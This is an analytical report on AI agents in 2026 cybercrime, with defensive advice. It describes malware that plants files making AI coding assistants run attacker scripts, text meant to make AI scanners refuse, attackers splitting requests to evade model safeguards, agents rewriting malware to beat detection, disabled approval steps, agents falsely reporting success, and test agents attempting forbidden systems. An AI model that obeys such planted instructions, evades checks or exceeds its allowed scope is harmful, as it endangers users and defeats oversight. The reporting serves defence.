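The Hacker News obtained details from Google about two credential stealers used by TeamPCP. The group used SANDCLOCK in March and April, and its successor, DUSTMAKER, from April onwards. DUSTMAKER runs on several operating systems, is designed for build pipelines, and mainly steals credentials that can support extortion. Unlike SANDCLOCK, it also targets AI coding assistants. It hides files in the project folders where these assistants keep their settings, and Mitchell reports that some of the files get an assistant to run the attacker's scripts. The scripts then run with whatever permissions the programmer gave the assistant.

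Some samples also carried text meant to make AI security scanners refuse to examine the file. A company that uses a model to review code should therefore never treat a refusal as a pass, and should inspect the file more closely.

Australian investigators estimate that TeamPCP hit more than 1,000 organisations, exposed over half a million credentials and copied at least 300 gigabytes of data (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Exposed credentials are those the attackers could have taken, so they may have used far fewer. Police charged two alleged members on 26 August. Charlie Eriksen, a malware researcher at Aikido Security, told Otto that the conditions that produced the group remain and "there will be another TeamPCP". Krebs on Security reports that the source code of one version of the group's self-copying program appeared online in May, so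 would-be successors could reuse it.

These accounts describe attacks on AI tools and contain little about whether TeamPCP itself used agents. The group matters here because it supplies other criminals with working credentials, and because its methods undermine the advice to install updates quickly, which is among the most common in security.

### When a response takes hours

Human review of security alerts depends on having hours to respond. Suppose an analyst opens an alert after 30 minutes, investigates for another 30, and needs an hour to get permission to disconnect an important server. A two-hour response works well against an intruder who needs a week to find anything valuable. At the internet provider that Microsoft investigated, a similar response may have prevented further theft, but it came too late to protect the subscriber records, which the attacker had reached within minutes.

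AI is only one reason for the shorter times. Mandiant's annual study of its investigations, covered in SecurityBrief's *Google Mandiant report spots faster, stealthier cyberattacks* (2026), found criminals rapidly handing access to victims over to other criminals early in attacks. A buyer who receives working access from a specialist can start at once, with or without an AI agent. The study also found intrusions that stayed hidden for a long time, and a patient human investigator is still useful against those.

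### Patching

The Bissa scanner and React2Keys both relied on React2Shell, a flaw that had a patch. Applying the patch would have stopped these attacks at the first step, no matter how much an agent had improved the scanner.

Many organisations patch too slowly to benefit. Officials at CISA, citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, wrote that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the agency's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. CyberScoop reports that the median time for a full fix was 43 days. An organisation that took that long to fix React2Shell would have finished on 15 January 2026. It would have been exposed throughout TeamPCP's apparent December campaign, but safe from new React2Shell attacks by the time of the Bissa operation's activity in April and React2Keys in November.

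A CISA directive of June 2026 gives US federal agencies until 7 December to adopt a timetable that requires them to fix the most urgent flaws within three days. This deadline is more practical than it sounds, because most flaws are not that urgent. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Even three days would have been too slow to stop the first React2Shell attacks, which began within hours.

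Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises preparing for a rush of updates as AI finds more flaws, and beginning with systems that face the internet. The criminals' scanners can reach those systems directly. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency also recommends installing updates by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems.

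TeamPCP's attacks complicate this advice, because a company that installed the new version of Trivy automatically on 19 March received the malware sooner than one that waited. When criminals are already exploiting a flaw, a company can install the fix as soon as possible. It can hold back routine releases of programming tools for a few days, so that researchers have time to notice any that contain malware. The delay helps only if someone else finds the malware first, and it doesn't protect against an urgent fix that is itself malicious.

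Patching a server also doesn't stop an attacker from using passwords they have already copied from it. The company has to replace every credential the attacker could have read, and Aqua Security's experience shows how much damage one missed credential can do.

Some systems cannot be updated because the maker has gone out of business or a factory machine depends on an old version. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes the NCSC's Paul Chichester as saying, "We can't patch everything." He recommended exposing fewer systems to attack, dealing with old ones and tightening control over who can log in to what. Reducing exposure helps because a scanner on the internet cannot exploit a server it cannot reach.

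### Making stolen credentials less useful

Many of these criminals were after credentials, so defenders can also limit what a thief gains. The DFIR Report advises companies to move passwords and keys out of configuration files, the Bissa scanner's main haul, and into a secret manager. A secret manager is a protected store that gives a program its credential when needed. The DFIR Report also recommends that credentials expire quickly and carry only the permissions they need.

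How much a short lifetime helps depends on how quickly the thief uses the credential. Suppose a harvest lasts six hours, the thefts occur at a steady rate, and each credential expires an hour after the system issued it. When the harvest ends, everything stolen in the first five hours has expired, along with about half of what the thief took in the last hour. Only about one credential in twelve still works:

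1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, or about 8 percent.

Promptly replacing stolen credentials makes them worthless to a criminal who planned to sell them the following week, but it does much less to stop one whose software uses each credential within seconds. An intruder who still controls the server can also collect the replacements as they arrive, as the attackers in the RAGFlow case intended to do.

Narrow permissions help even when a thief uses a stolen key quickly. If the key in the library's phone app can read only the loans of the member who has logged in, someone who extracts it gets one person's loans instead of the whole database. In the earlier formula, *p × G > C*, narrow permissions reduce the gain *G* and short lifetimes reduce the chance of success *p*. Both can once again make a small organisation unprofitable to attack.

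Decoy credentials work at the next stage, when criminals test what they have stolen. A company places a fake key, often called a canary token, among its real ones. Any attempt to log in with it triggers an alert, and because the key has no legitimate use, the alert is strong evidence of an intruder.

Automated testing should make decoy keys more effective. If one key in a collection of 100 is a decoy, software that tests them all is certain to use it, while a person who picks out five promising keys has a 5 percent chance of doing so. The operators of React2Keys and Recon both tested credentials in bulk, so a decoy in either collection could have warned its owner while most of the other credentials were still untested. Criminals may adapt by teaching their agents to recognise common decoys. The alert also comes after the theft, so the owner still has to replace the real keys quickly.

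### Controlling outgoing traffic and spending

Companies tend to inspect incoming network traffic more closely than outgoing traffic. The server behind the library's website needs to reach its database and perhaps an email service, but has no reason to contact an unknown computer abroad. The DFIR Report recommends sending outgoing connections from such servers through a checkpoint that records them and can block them.

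Restrictions on outbound traffic can interrupt an attack after the break-in, when the intruder tries to download more tools, receive instructions or send data out. They are less effective against an exploit that returns data in the server's reply to the attacker's request, because a web server has to answer its visitors. The restrictions also have to cover every machine, because an intruder can send traffic through any that is left out, as happened at the internet provider.

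Controls on outgoing traffic may be the best remedy for the failure of address blocking. In the six-hour campaign, the first victim could have noticed that its hijacked cloud had suddenly begun to contact many unfamiliar systems. It was therefore the company best placed to stop the scanning, but it also had the least reason to expect that its own computers were attacking others.

Spending limits apply when a criminal uses their access to get computing power. In the case that began with an exposed GitHub token, Mitchell describes how the attacker asked for a higher quota, or usage cap, for graphics hardware. If someone outside the account must approve the increase, the request can expose the intruder. A company that doesn't use AI can go further and block all AI services in its cloud.

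A monthly limit of $500 on an AI key caps how much a thief can spend, and an alert at $100 might reveal the theft earlier. Neither would necessarily catch an attacker who wants the key for cover and keeps its use low. The limit also lets a thief shut down the owner's product for the rest of the month by using up the budget.

### Automated response and the companies that sell it

If an attack takes minutes, some of the response has to be automatic. Software can cancel a suspicious login session, suspend a key or cut a server off from the network within seconds. If software had suspended the internet provider's database account in the first few minutes, the attacker might not have reached the subscriber records.

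Automatic systems also act on false alarms. Suppose a company's employees log in 50,000 times a day and its software wrongly flags one legitimate login in 1,000. If the software suspends every flagged account, it locks out 50 employees a day. In a 30-day month with one real attack, that is 1,500 mistaken lockouts for one intruder stopped. At a hospital, some of those lockouts could delay treatment.

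Companies can limit the disruption by automating actions that are easy to reverse, such as asking the user to log in again, and letting a person decide whether to shut down an important system. They can also reserve the strongest automatic response for the most reliable signals, such as a login with a decoy credential, which no employee should ever use.

Security companies often argue that customers need AI agents of their own. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* has a section headed "We Need Agents to Fight Agents" and says manual security work cannot cope with autonomous attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the group's November findings on autonomous attacks and also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. The argument that manual work is too slow is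 reasonable, but it does not show that a particular product stops attacks, or that a company with unpatched servers should buy one before patching them.

Government agencies with nothing to sell give more ordinary advice. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that AI lets attackers exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale. In *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), it encouraged defenders to look for ways AI can help them. Two months later, in *Frontier AI* (2026), it still considered "effective security controls" the best line of defence. The British agency's recommendations on updates, exposed systems and logins take the same approach.

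Vendors sometimes support this view against their own commercial interest, which makes it more convincing. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures". That judgement predates most of the cases here, but a missing patch and an exposed GitHub token are failures of the same kind. The DFIR Report has customers too, but its recommendations deserve some weight because it based them on a criminal's own files and most don't require a particular product.

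### What AI companies can do

The companies that run the models can also interrupt an attack by refusing the attacker's requests. Google lists three measures for Gemini: classifiers, protections inside the model, and closing malicious accounts. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and estimates whether they involve misuse. Protections inside the model come from training it to refuse certain requests, so they still apply if the classifier misses one.

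Both have trouble with attacks presented as legitimate work, such as a security test. The Chinese group that misused Claude Code in 2025 got around them by splitting its attacks into harmless-looking jobs. A provider is more likely to spot misuse if it examines a whole account, where hundreds of unrelated targets in one night would look strange. But a strict classifier would also block security staff who need to test their own systems.

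Closing an account can stop an agent partway through an attack. Mitchell reports that Google closed accounts to disrupt several of the campaigns in its September report, and used what it learned to improve its models' safety systems. It is hard to tell how long the disruption lasts. The attacker's instruction files and software are usually on machines the AI company does not control, so the attacker can connect them to a new account and continue. Discounted accounts are on sale, so the attacker may lose more time than money to a ban.

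The attacker can also switch to another company's model. Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, reports in *CARLIY0S* that a criminal group used Grok, Kimi and Claude models against Latin American banks. If Anthropic had banned the group, the group could have kept using Grok and Kimi, whose makers might not have known about the ban.

If one company shares the web addresses, file names or working habits it has linked to an attacker, others can search their own records for the same signs. Published reports share some of this information with defenders in general, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says that is one purpose of its tracker. Private warnings can be quicker and more detailed. After the Bissa investigation, The DFIR Report notified the major victims directly so that they could replace credentials the operator had not yet used.

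Stolen keys make bans harder to use, because closing the account punishes the key's rightful owner. The provider can contact the owner and replace the key, but a criminal with many stolen keys moves to the next one.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its learned numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. No company sees the requests or can cut off the user, and users can train away the model's refusals. The Hacker News reports that UNC6508, a Chinese-linked espionage group, is suspected of running an open-weight model inside victims' clouds, which would keep its requests away from AI companies. A profit-driven criminal could do the same.

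Running a large model this way takes powerful hardware, and a criminal who doesn't want to pay for it has to hijack someone else's. The AI company can no longer help at that point, but the owner of the hijacked cloud account and the cloud provider still can, because a sudden demand for graphics chips is hard to hide from the provider.

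## How much of the work do humans still do?

In every criminal case described so far, a person started the attack. The cases differ in how many later decisions that person left to the AI. An attacker who can leave more decisions to the AI needs to know less and can run more attacks at once.

### Three levels of autonomy

Suppose a thief wants the member records of the library from the earlier examples. At the advisory level, the thief asks a model to explain an error message or write some code, decides whether the answer is good, and carries out the attack personally. At the directed level, an agent runs the commands, but the thief chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. At the delegated level, the thief gives an agent the library's web address and a goal in the evening, the agent chooses all the steps, and the thief reads the results the next morning.

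Kidwai (2026) explains in *Google Issues Ominous Warning* that frameworks such as ARTEX make delegation easy because a planner agent takes the user's goal and divides the work among other agents.

Anthropic used a similar scale for the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. At one end, attackers talked to Claude as they would to an engineering assistant. At the other, multi-agent frameworks attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input. Anthropic put the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies at the autonomous end. The other placements in this table are based on what investigators published about each case.

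| Criminal case | What the person did | What the AI did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Planned the campaign | Wrote the exploit and probably helped find the flaw | Advisory |
| Bissa scanner | Ran the scanner and chose which victims to pursue | Explained, troubleshot and improved the scanner | Directed |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Set the methods and gave directions throughout | Ran scans and intrusions, drafted ransom notes | Directed |
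| Nine Mexican government agencies | Typed 1,088 prompts | Ran 5,317 commands | Directed |
| Six-hour credential theft | Supplied the goal, instruction files and cloud access | Managed scans, fixed errors, changed addresses | Delegated |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Set general goals | Worked out how to reach and copy the data | Delegated |
| Roughly thirty AI companies | Wrote a file for each target | Studied the targets and tried to break in | Delegated |

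The zero-day exploit's placement is the least certain, because Google had the criminals' script but no record of how they used a model to produce it.

The campaign against AI companies counts as delegated because the person directing it mainly just specified the targets in advance. The same criminal also ran an open-source testing platform against live web applications. Its agents found and exploited flaws in the same run, without supervision, and saved any credentials they found for the criminal to collect.

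One operation can combine several levels of human involvement. Russian spies whom Anthropic caught made each targeting decision themselves, then directed Claude as it ran commands in the victims' networks. Whenever security software detected their malware, agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Scheduled jobs also renewed the spies' stolen access tokens automatically. A profit-driven attacker could divide the work in the same way, so the labels in the table describe the main part of each attack and may not fit every task.

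### What Google had not seen by September

Reports differ on what Google said in September that it had not seen attackers do. SecurityBrief Asia supports the narrower version, which CyberInsider also reported, that Google had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system that discovered zero-days and exploited them against real targets. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the researchers considered the change incremental.

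To pass Google's limit, a system has to find an unknown flaw (a zero-day) and use it to attack someone's working computers without a person taking over in between. Attackers had already managed parts of this. Agents in the six-hour campaign attacked real systems largely by themselves, though apparently without a zero-day. In the May case, the criminals had one, but people planned how to use it.

A group of Chinese-speaking operators gave Claude much of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considers their operation espionage and identified two of them as undergraduates. They set up loops in which Claude studied the built-in software of network security devices, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit and tried it on a copy of the device in the group's own laboratory. If the exploit failed, Claude edited it and tried again. One loop produced more than a dozen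 possible zero-days in a month.

The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of devices at government organisations, but in a workflow separate from discovery. Exploits that worked in the laboratory went into a private collection, and the operators could choose which ones to use and against whom.

### What changed in the November report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's central finding in its 16 November report was that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", as Markovic quotes it. The task was new, since the agents in the six-hour campaign had kept a harvesting operation running, whereas this system identified a flaw and wrote the exploit for it.

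The evidence came from an exposed server that held a multi-agent framework called exploit_agent. The framework started from security updates, because comparing a program before and after an update shows what its maker changed. Suppose an update to library lending software adds a check that visitors have logged in before they can see a list of loans. The change reveals that the old version had no such check, and every library that hasn't installed the update is still running that version.

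Exploit_agent compared two versions of popular web applications, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. Skilled attackers have long made such comparisons by hand. Exploit_agent could use several commercial models as well as models running on the attacker's own machines.

It is less certain that the framework succeeded. The server held data stolen from victims, but also conventional scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker send commands to a hijacked web server. The attackers could have used either the framework or these scripts to steal the data. A note in a settings file described the model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests a trial. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

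The operator's motive is also unclear. Notes on the server were in Russian, and victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Some scripts removed web shells that other attackers had planted. A profit motive is plausible, because criminals who mine cryptocurrency or sell access have a commercial reason to remove competitors. But a spy may also want to be the only intruder, and governments often target foreign media organisations.

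The other cases behind the November warning involve both criminals and states. Markovic reports that financially motivated attackers and suspected Chinese espionage groups were both experimenting with ready-made frameworks, and that one Chinese-linked group was building its own, probably for espionage. Matthews adds that attackers had used a framework called Cairn in intrusions against targets including the US aerospace sector, and a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes more uses of Cairn against the kinds of organisations that spies usually target.

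The clearest profit-driven use of such a framework remains the ARTEX attack on South Korean financial institutions. It shows that criminals were using this kind of software, but not that they had a system like exploit_agent. The claim about removing the human rests on evidence from one server, and it is unclear whether its owner was after money.

Google's publicity suggested more autonomy than its own rating of the threat did. The company announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and described attackers' systems as working "without human involvement", but it rated the threat at "Stage 5". Mancini (2026) explains in *Google*, a report for The Hill, that at Stage 5 AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The description and the rating are compatible if the human sets up the system and collects the results, while the AI does everything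 between the software update and the attack.

### The zero-day at a university

Exploit_agent did not exceed Google's September limit, because it worked from flaws that already had patches. A case that Amazon disclosed four days later did exceed it. Amazon's investigators had found the operator's prompts and the agents' output on a server running Cairn that anyone on the internet could open. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the targets were universities in East Asia. The operator supplied a list of addresses and asked for "shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine.

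The agents spent most of their time on attacks that failed. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes about 16 hours of attempts on a database server that required no password. The agents tried several ways to turn access to the database into control of the machine, and none worked. Greig reports 148 actions, or about one every six and a half minutes, so the agents' advantage here was persistence more than speed. They then collected about 80 real user names from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords over six hours, again without success.

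Finally, they turned to an open-source program that uses AI to help label medical images. They found that it mishandled the names of uploaded files, which let them write files anywhere on the server. They went from studying the program's interface to writing the first file in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the same flaw to take full control of the machine.

The attacker stepped in for one session, giving the agents a route into a second university's network, which ran the same program, and telling them to attack other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had used the new flaw to open that route. The attacker therefore chose the targets and decided how to exploit the flaw further, but Amazon found that the agents planned and adjusted their attacks "without the operator choosing each next step".

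According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day and moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China. The activity began on 8 September, the day Google published its September findings. Google's limit therefore accurately described what the company had seen, but attackers were exceeding it that same week.

This worked at one university and perhaps a second, and it may have taken some luck, since the vulnerable program happened to be on the network. It also wasn't a criminal case, and no profit-driven attacker in the cases described here has been caught doing the same. But Cairn is free to download, and the operator wrote so little that almost anyone could copy it.

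### The decisions people kept

Anthropic reported that AI agents were becoming more autonomous, but said humans "have retained the decisions that matter most to them", such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

Attackers have good reasons to make these decisions themselves. Choosing a target takes minutes, so delegating it saves little time, and a bad choice can draw in a powerful country's police. Reviewing results lets them catch an agent's false reports of success. Selling data or negotiating a ransom means dealing with people who may lie, refuse or be undercover officers. AI can still help with the preparation. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had chosen to run an online shop for stolen payment cards and used a stolen AI key to continue developing it.

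Attackers have begun to delegate parts of these decisions too. The criminal who attacked AI companies had software review the agents' work by retesting any access they reported. In another case, an attacker sent a request through Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. When the agent's first attack failed because the target's settings did not match the exploit, it looked for more valuable targets, picked a different program to attack and obtained exploit code for it. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that the attacker had switched off the requirement for human approval. The agent's choice of which software to attack can largely determine who the victims are.

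In the same case, the attacker was still needed because the agent could not get past some login protections. The attacker then took over and attacked other systems by conventional means.

Anthropic also cautioned that more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful. Several of the most serious breaches in its study came from operations where "a human directed every step". Autonomy lets an attacker do more, faster and at lower cost, but the damage also depends on what the victim holds and what the attacker does with it. The Russian spies, who chose each target themselves, took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government technology authority in North Africa. The Cairn agents worked on one server for 16 hours without step-by-step direction and got nothing from it.

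An attack's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how urgently a company should respond. A person who already has an administrator's password and uses AI only for advice may do more damage than many AI agents still looking for a way in.

### The novice who breached 14 companies

If agents can choose the steps of an attack, the attacker may no longer need to know them. The best-known test of this idea came in June 2026, when a beginner breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. Fadilpašić wrote that the agents "did all the legwork".

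A vague prompt leaves a lot of work to the agent. An experienced attacker might tell it which part of a website to examine, which kind of flaw to look for and what result would confirm one. A beginner may only be able to name the company and the outcome they want. The agent then has to decide what to check, write the commands, interpret the replies and change its approach after an error. Before AI, gaining access was the most difficult stage of an intrusion because it required these skills.

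The case therefore supports Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", at least for the break-in. Anthropic's investigators find that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. They saw one politically motivated person break into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, with agents doing much of the work. That person also used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four websites.

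However, vague prompts are weak evidence that an operator lacks skill. The Cairn operator gave an equally simple goal and may have been an experienced spy who saw no need to write more. An expert can keep a prompt brief because they can recognise a bad result and step in, while a beginner has to accept whatever the agent reports.

The novice left "a few gaping holes in his work", in Fadilpašić's words. Agents enabled him to break into companies, but he lacked the experience to notice what he was doing wrong. An agent works towards the goal in its instructions, so it may not hide the attacker's identity, protect the stolen data or delete records unless told to, and a beginner may not know to ask.

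Agents can also make such mistakes themselves. The DeepSeek-based agent that chose its own targets started a file server in its home directory, which exposed its operator's session records and settings to Unit 42's researchers. The operator had removed the approval step, where someone who understood the command could have stopped it, though a novice might well have approved it.

More experienced attackers also make careless mistakes. The Bissa operator, whom researchers considered competent, left a server open, as did the operators of Recon, exploit_agent and Cairn. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a cloud computer and several Telegram credentials. A serious mistake doesn't prove that the attacker was a beginner. These cases also suggest that agents have not yet made attackers good at protecting themselves, although investigators learn most about the ones who make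 mistakes.

A novice also depends on finding weak targets. Markovic reports that the ready-made frameworks can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. Google's analysts, according to Markovic, think the tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. A beginner may be able to break into fourteen poorly protected companies and still fail against a well-protected one.

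Expertise matters most when something goes wrong. An experienced criminal can take over when an agent gets blocked, recognize when a step only appears to have worked, and judge whether a victim is likely to pay or whether a buyer is a police officer. A novice can ask a model for help with these problems but can't independently tell whether its advice is sound. Google's analysts expect the tools to become stealthier and need less human involvement as models improve, which would reduce experienced criminals' technical advantage first.

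## How far does the evidence show a change in cybercrime as a whole?

The novice who breached 14 companies shows that agents can make a beginner dangerous, but one case cannot establish how many such attackers there are or whether agents have increased victims' losses from cybercrime.

Public discussion often conflates three claims. The first is that some criminals use agents. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish this, and the Bissa operator's session records are almost enough on their own. The second is that agents make criminals more effective. Establishing this requires a comparison with what the same people would have achieved without agents. The third and broadest is that agents have raised the total harm from cybercrime. Establishing this requires reliable totals over several years and a reason to attribute the change to agents.

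Criminals can become more effective without total harm rising in proportion. Suppose agents help ten thieves find the same unprotected library database. All ten get the members' records, but the tenth theft probably does less damage than the first. But harm could rise sharply if agents lead criminals to small organisations that nobody would have bothered to attack before.

### What each source can see

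Google Threat Intelligence Group gets some of its information from Mandiant's clients, who have noticed a break-in and can pay for specialists. Small firms often don't notice break-ins and can't pay for help, so Google may miss many of the victims that cheap attacks would reach. But clients tend to call Mandiant about serious cases, which may make the average attack look more advanced than it is.

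Records of AI use have a different gap and understate adoption, because an attacker who uses DeepSeek, or runs an open-weight model on a hijacked computer, appears in neither Google's records nor Anthropic's. The choice of cases to publish has the opposite effect. Anthropic warns that its September case studies "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found.

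*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view of Claude's misuse, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. About 80 percent of them had misused Claude Code, a coding agent. However, the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify the user's techniques. This may have favoured agent users, because a coding agent probably leaves a fuller record than a short chat.

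The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who writes dangerous malware but never uses it can still score highly. The rise gives defenders good reason to worry, but it does not measure how much damage attackers did.

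Exposed servers show most directly what criminals ask agents to do, but only for operators careless enough to leave them open. Investigators may also catch a larger share of agent users than of other attackers because the tools leave noisy traces, which Otto (2026) also reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Suppose 10 of 100 attackers use agents, and investigators catch 30 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest. They would catch three agent users and nine others, so agents would appear in a quarter of known cases even though only a tenth of attackers used them. If skilled criminals run agents quietly, known cases would instead understate agent use.

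### Commercial interests

Google sells both AI models and security services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report presents its findings alongside an invitation to request a product demonstration. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of criminal forums, that security companies have an incentive to present "small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon".

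AI companies have more mixed incentives when they report misuse. A report that criminals did impressive things with Claude advertises the model's ability, but it may also alarm customers and regulators. A company also has more reason to publish the attacks it stopped than the ones it missed.

These interests probably affect the choice of cases and the wording of headlines more than the basic facts. Competing companies have described similar operations, and the FBI, which has no product to sell, has documented a large data theft with ARTEX. Academics can have leanings too. Hughes and colleagues call their paper critical, and part of it concerns general objections to generative AI.

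### Do all attackers now use AI?

John Hultquist of Google told The Hacker News in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He added that their operations had benefited.

A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email uses AI "in some capacity", so in that broad sense the statement is plausible for most attackers. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, whose methods criminals share, and found that 159 (95 percent) used language models. The survey circulated in public security communities and among peers, so it may have attracted people who were keen on AI, but 95 percent is high even allowing for that.

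Although 95 percent of the professional testers used AI, only 60 of those 159 users, or 38 percent, said they usually gave the model a goal and let it choose the steps. Criminals may work differently, but the testers' answers show that evidence of someone using AI doesn't by itself show that they use agents.

"All" is probably too strong. Hughes and colleagues found that members of some programming-focused forums still treated AI-written code as a breach of the community's values. The claim that every attacker has benefited is harder to support, because forum members also complained about AI-written projects that they couldn't maintain or sell. Nobody could check every attacker, and Hultquist said "assume". The assumption is sensible advice for defenders, because preparing for an attacker with AI does little harm if the attacker doesn't have it.

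Criminals can also use AI without it changing the result much. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes extortionists who study the profile pages of senior law-firm partners, then trick them by email and phone into giving up data. Coveware, which sells help with ransom cases, expects the campaign to affect most of the 100 firms on a well-known list of leading American law firms. It says these groups do not use sophisticated technical methods. A chatbot could help with the research or the emails, but the attack depends on deceiving a person.

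### Why uplift is hard to measure

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Investigators can see only what happened with AI, so they have to estimate how much harm the attacker would have caused without it.

Stolen files don't show how much an AI agent added to a theft, because they would look the same whatever the criminal would have done without it. Suppose an agent helps a criminal steal 3,000 credentials. If the criminal would otherwise have stolen 2,400 with an existing script, the agent added 600. If they would have hired a programmer and stolen all 3,000 a week later, the agent saved time and wages but added no victims. If they would have given up, it added all 3,000.

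The estimate depends heavily on what criminals could already automate. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces one form of mass extortion to early 2021. The criminal group CL0P would buy a zero-day exploit for widely used business software, copy data from as many organisations as possible before anyone noticed, and extort each of them. The first campaign affected more than 100 organisations. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

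CL0P had run five such campaigns by the end of 2025. Serious criminals did not type every command by hand, so comparing an agent with someone who does would exaggerate what AI adds. Coveware argues that these campaigns have become less effective as extortion, so stealing from more organisations does not guarantee more income.

How much AI helps criminals also depends on which stage of the crime it speeds up. Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 to move through a victim's network. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance on Dread, a large darknet forum. They analysed about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine fraud communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. Users often discussed generative AI in the communities that share hacking skills, stolen card data and fraud techniques,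 but rarely in those devoted to forging documents, exploiting banks and laundering money.

What criminals say on forums is an imperfect guide to what they do, and the Dread data end before most of the 2026 agent cases. But if AI mainly helps with preparation, the later stages limit how much it speeds up the whole crime. Suppose a fraud takes three days to prepare and seven to turn into money. Cutting the preparation to one day makes that stage three times as fast but shortens the whole crime only from ten days to eight.

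This may be changing. In the second half of the year they studied, Guru and colleagues saw more attackers use Claude to list the accounts on a system and to automate copying data, steps that usually follow a break-in.

### Experiments with and without AI

Experiments can compare people attempting attacks with and without AI, a comparison that real cases lack. The research organisation RAND ran one for the British government between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to leading AI models and the other half none. Each group attempted three complete attacks on practice systems.

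Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, which slowed them down.

The results changed within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

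Together, the two RAND studies suggest that results from 2025 chatbots are a poor guide to what a criminal can do with a 2026 agent. But the later study tested an agent against undefended systems. A company's security team might have noticed and stopped the attack. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include active defenders.

Yu and colleagues ran the closest test of what an agent adds to a person's work. They matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, while the other had no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The researchers also let the agent work alone for the same time. They scored each security problem a participant demonstrated from one to eight points, depending on its severity.

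| Result | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of problems found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Average attempts on forbidden systems | 25 | 0.4 | 73 |

The person with the agent did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. This is strong evidence that agents make people more effective at breaking into systems, at least in a test network. The result doesn't show that agents cause two and a half times as much harm, because participants did not have to avoid the police, sell data or collect a ransom.

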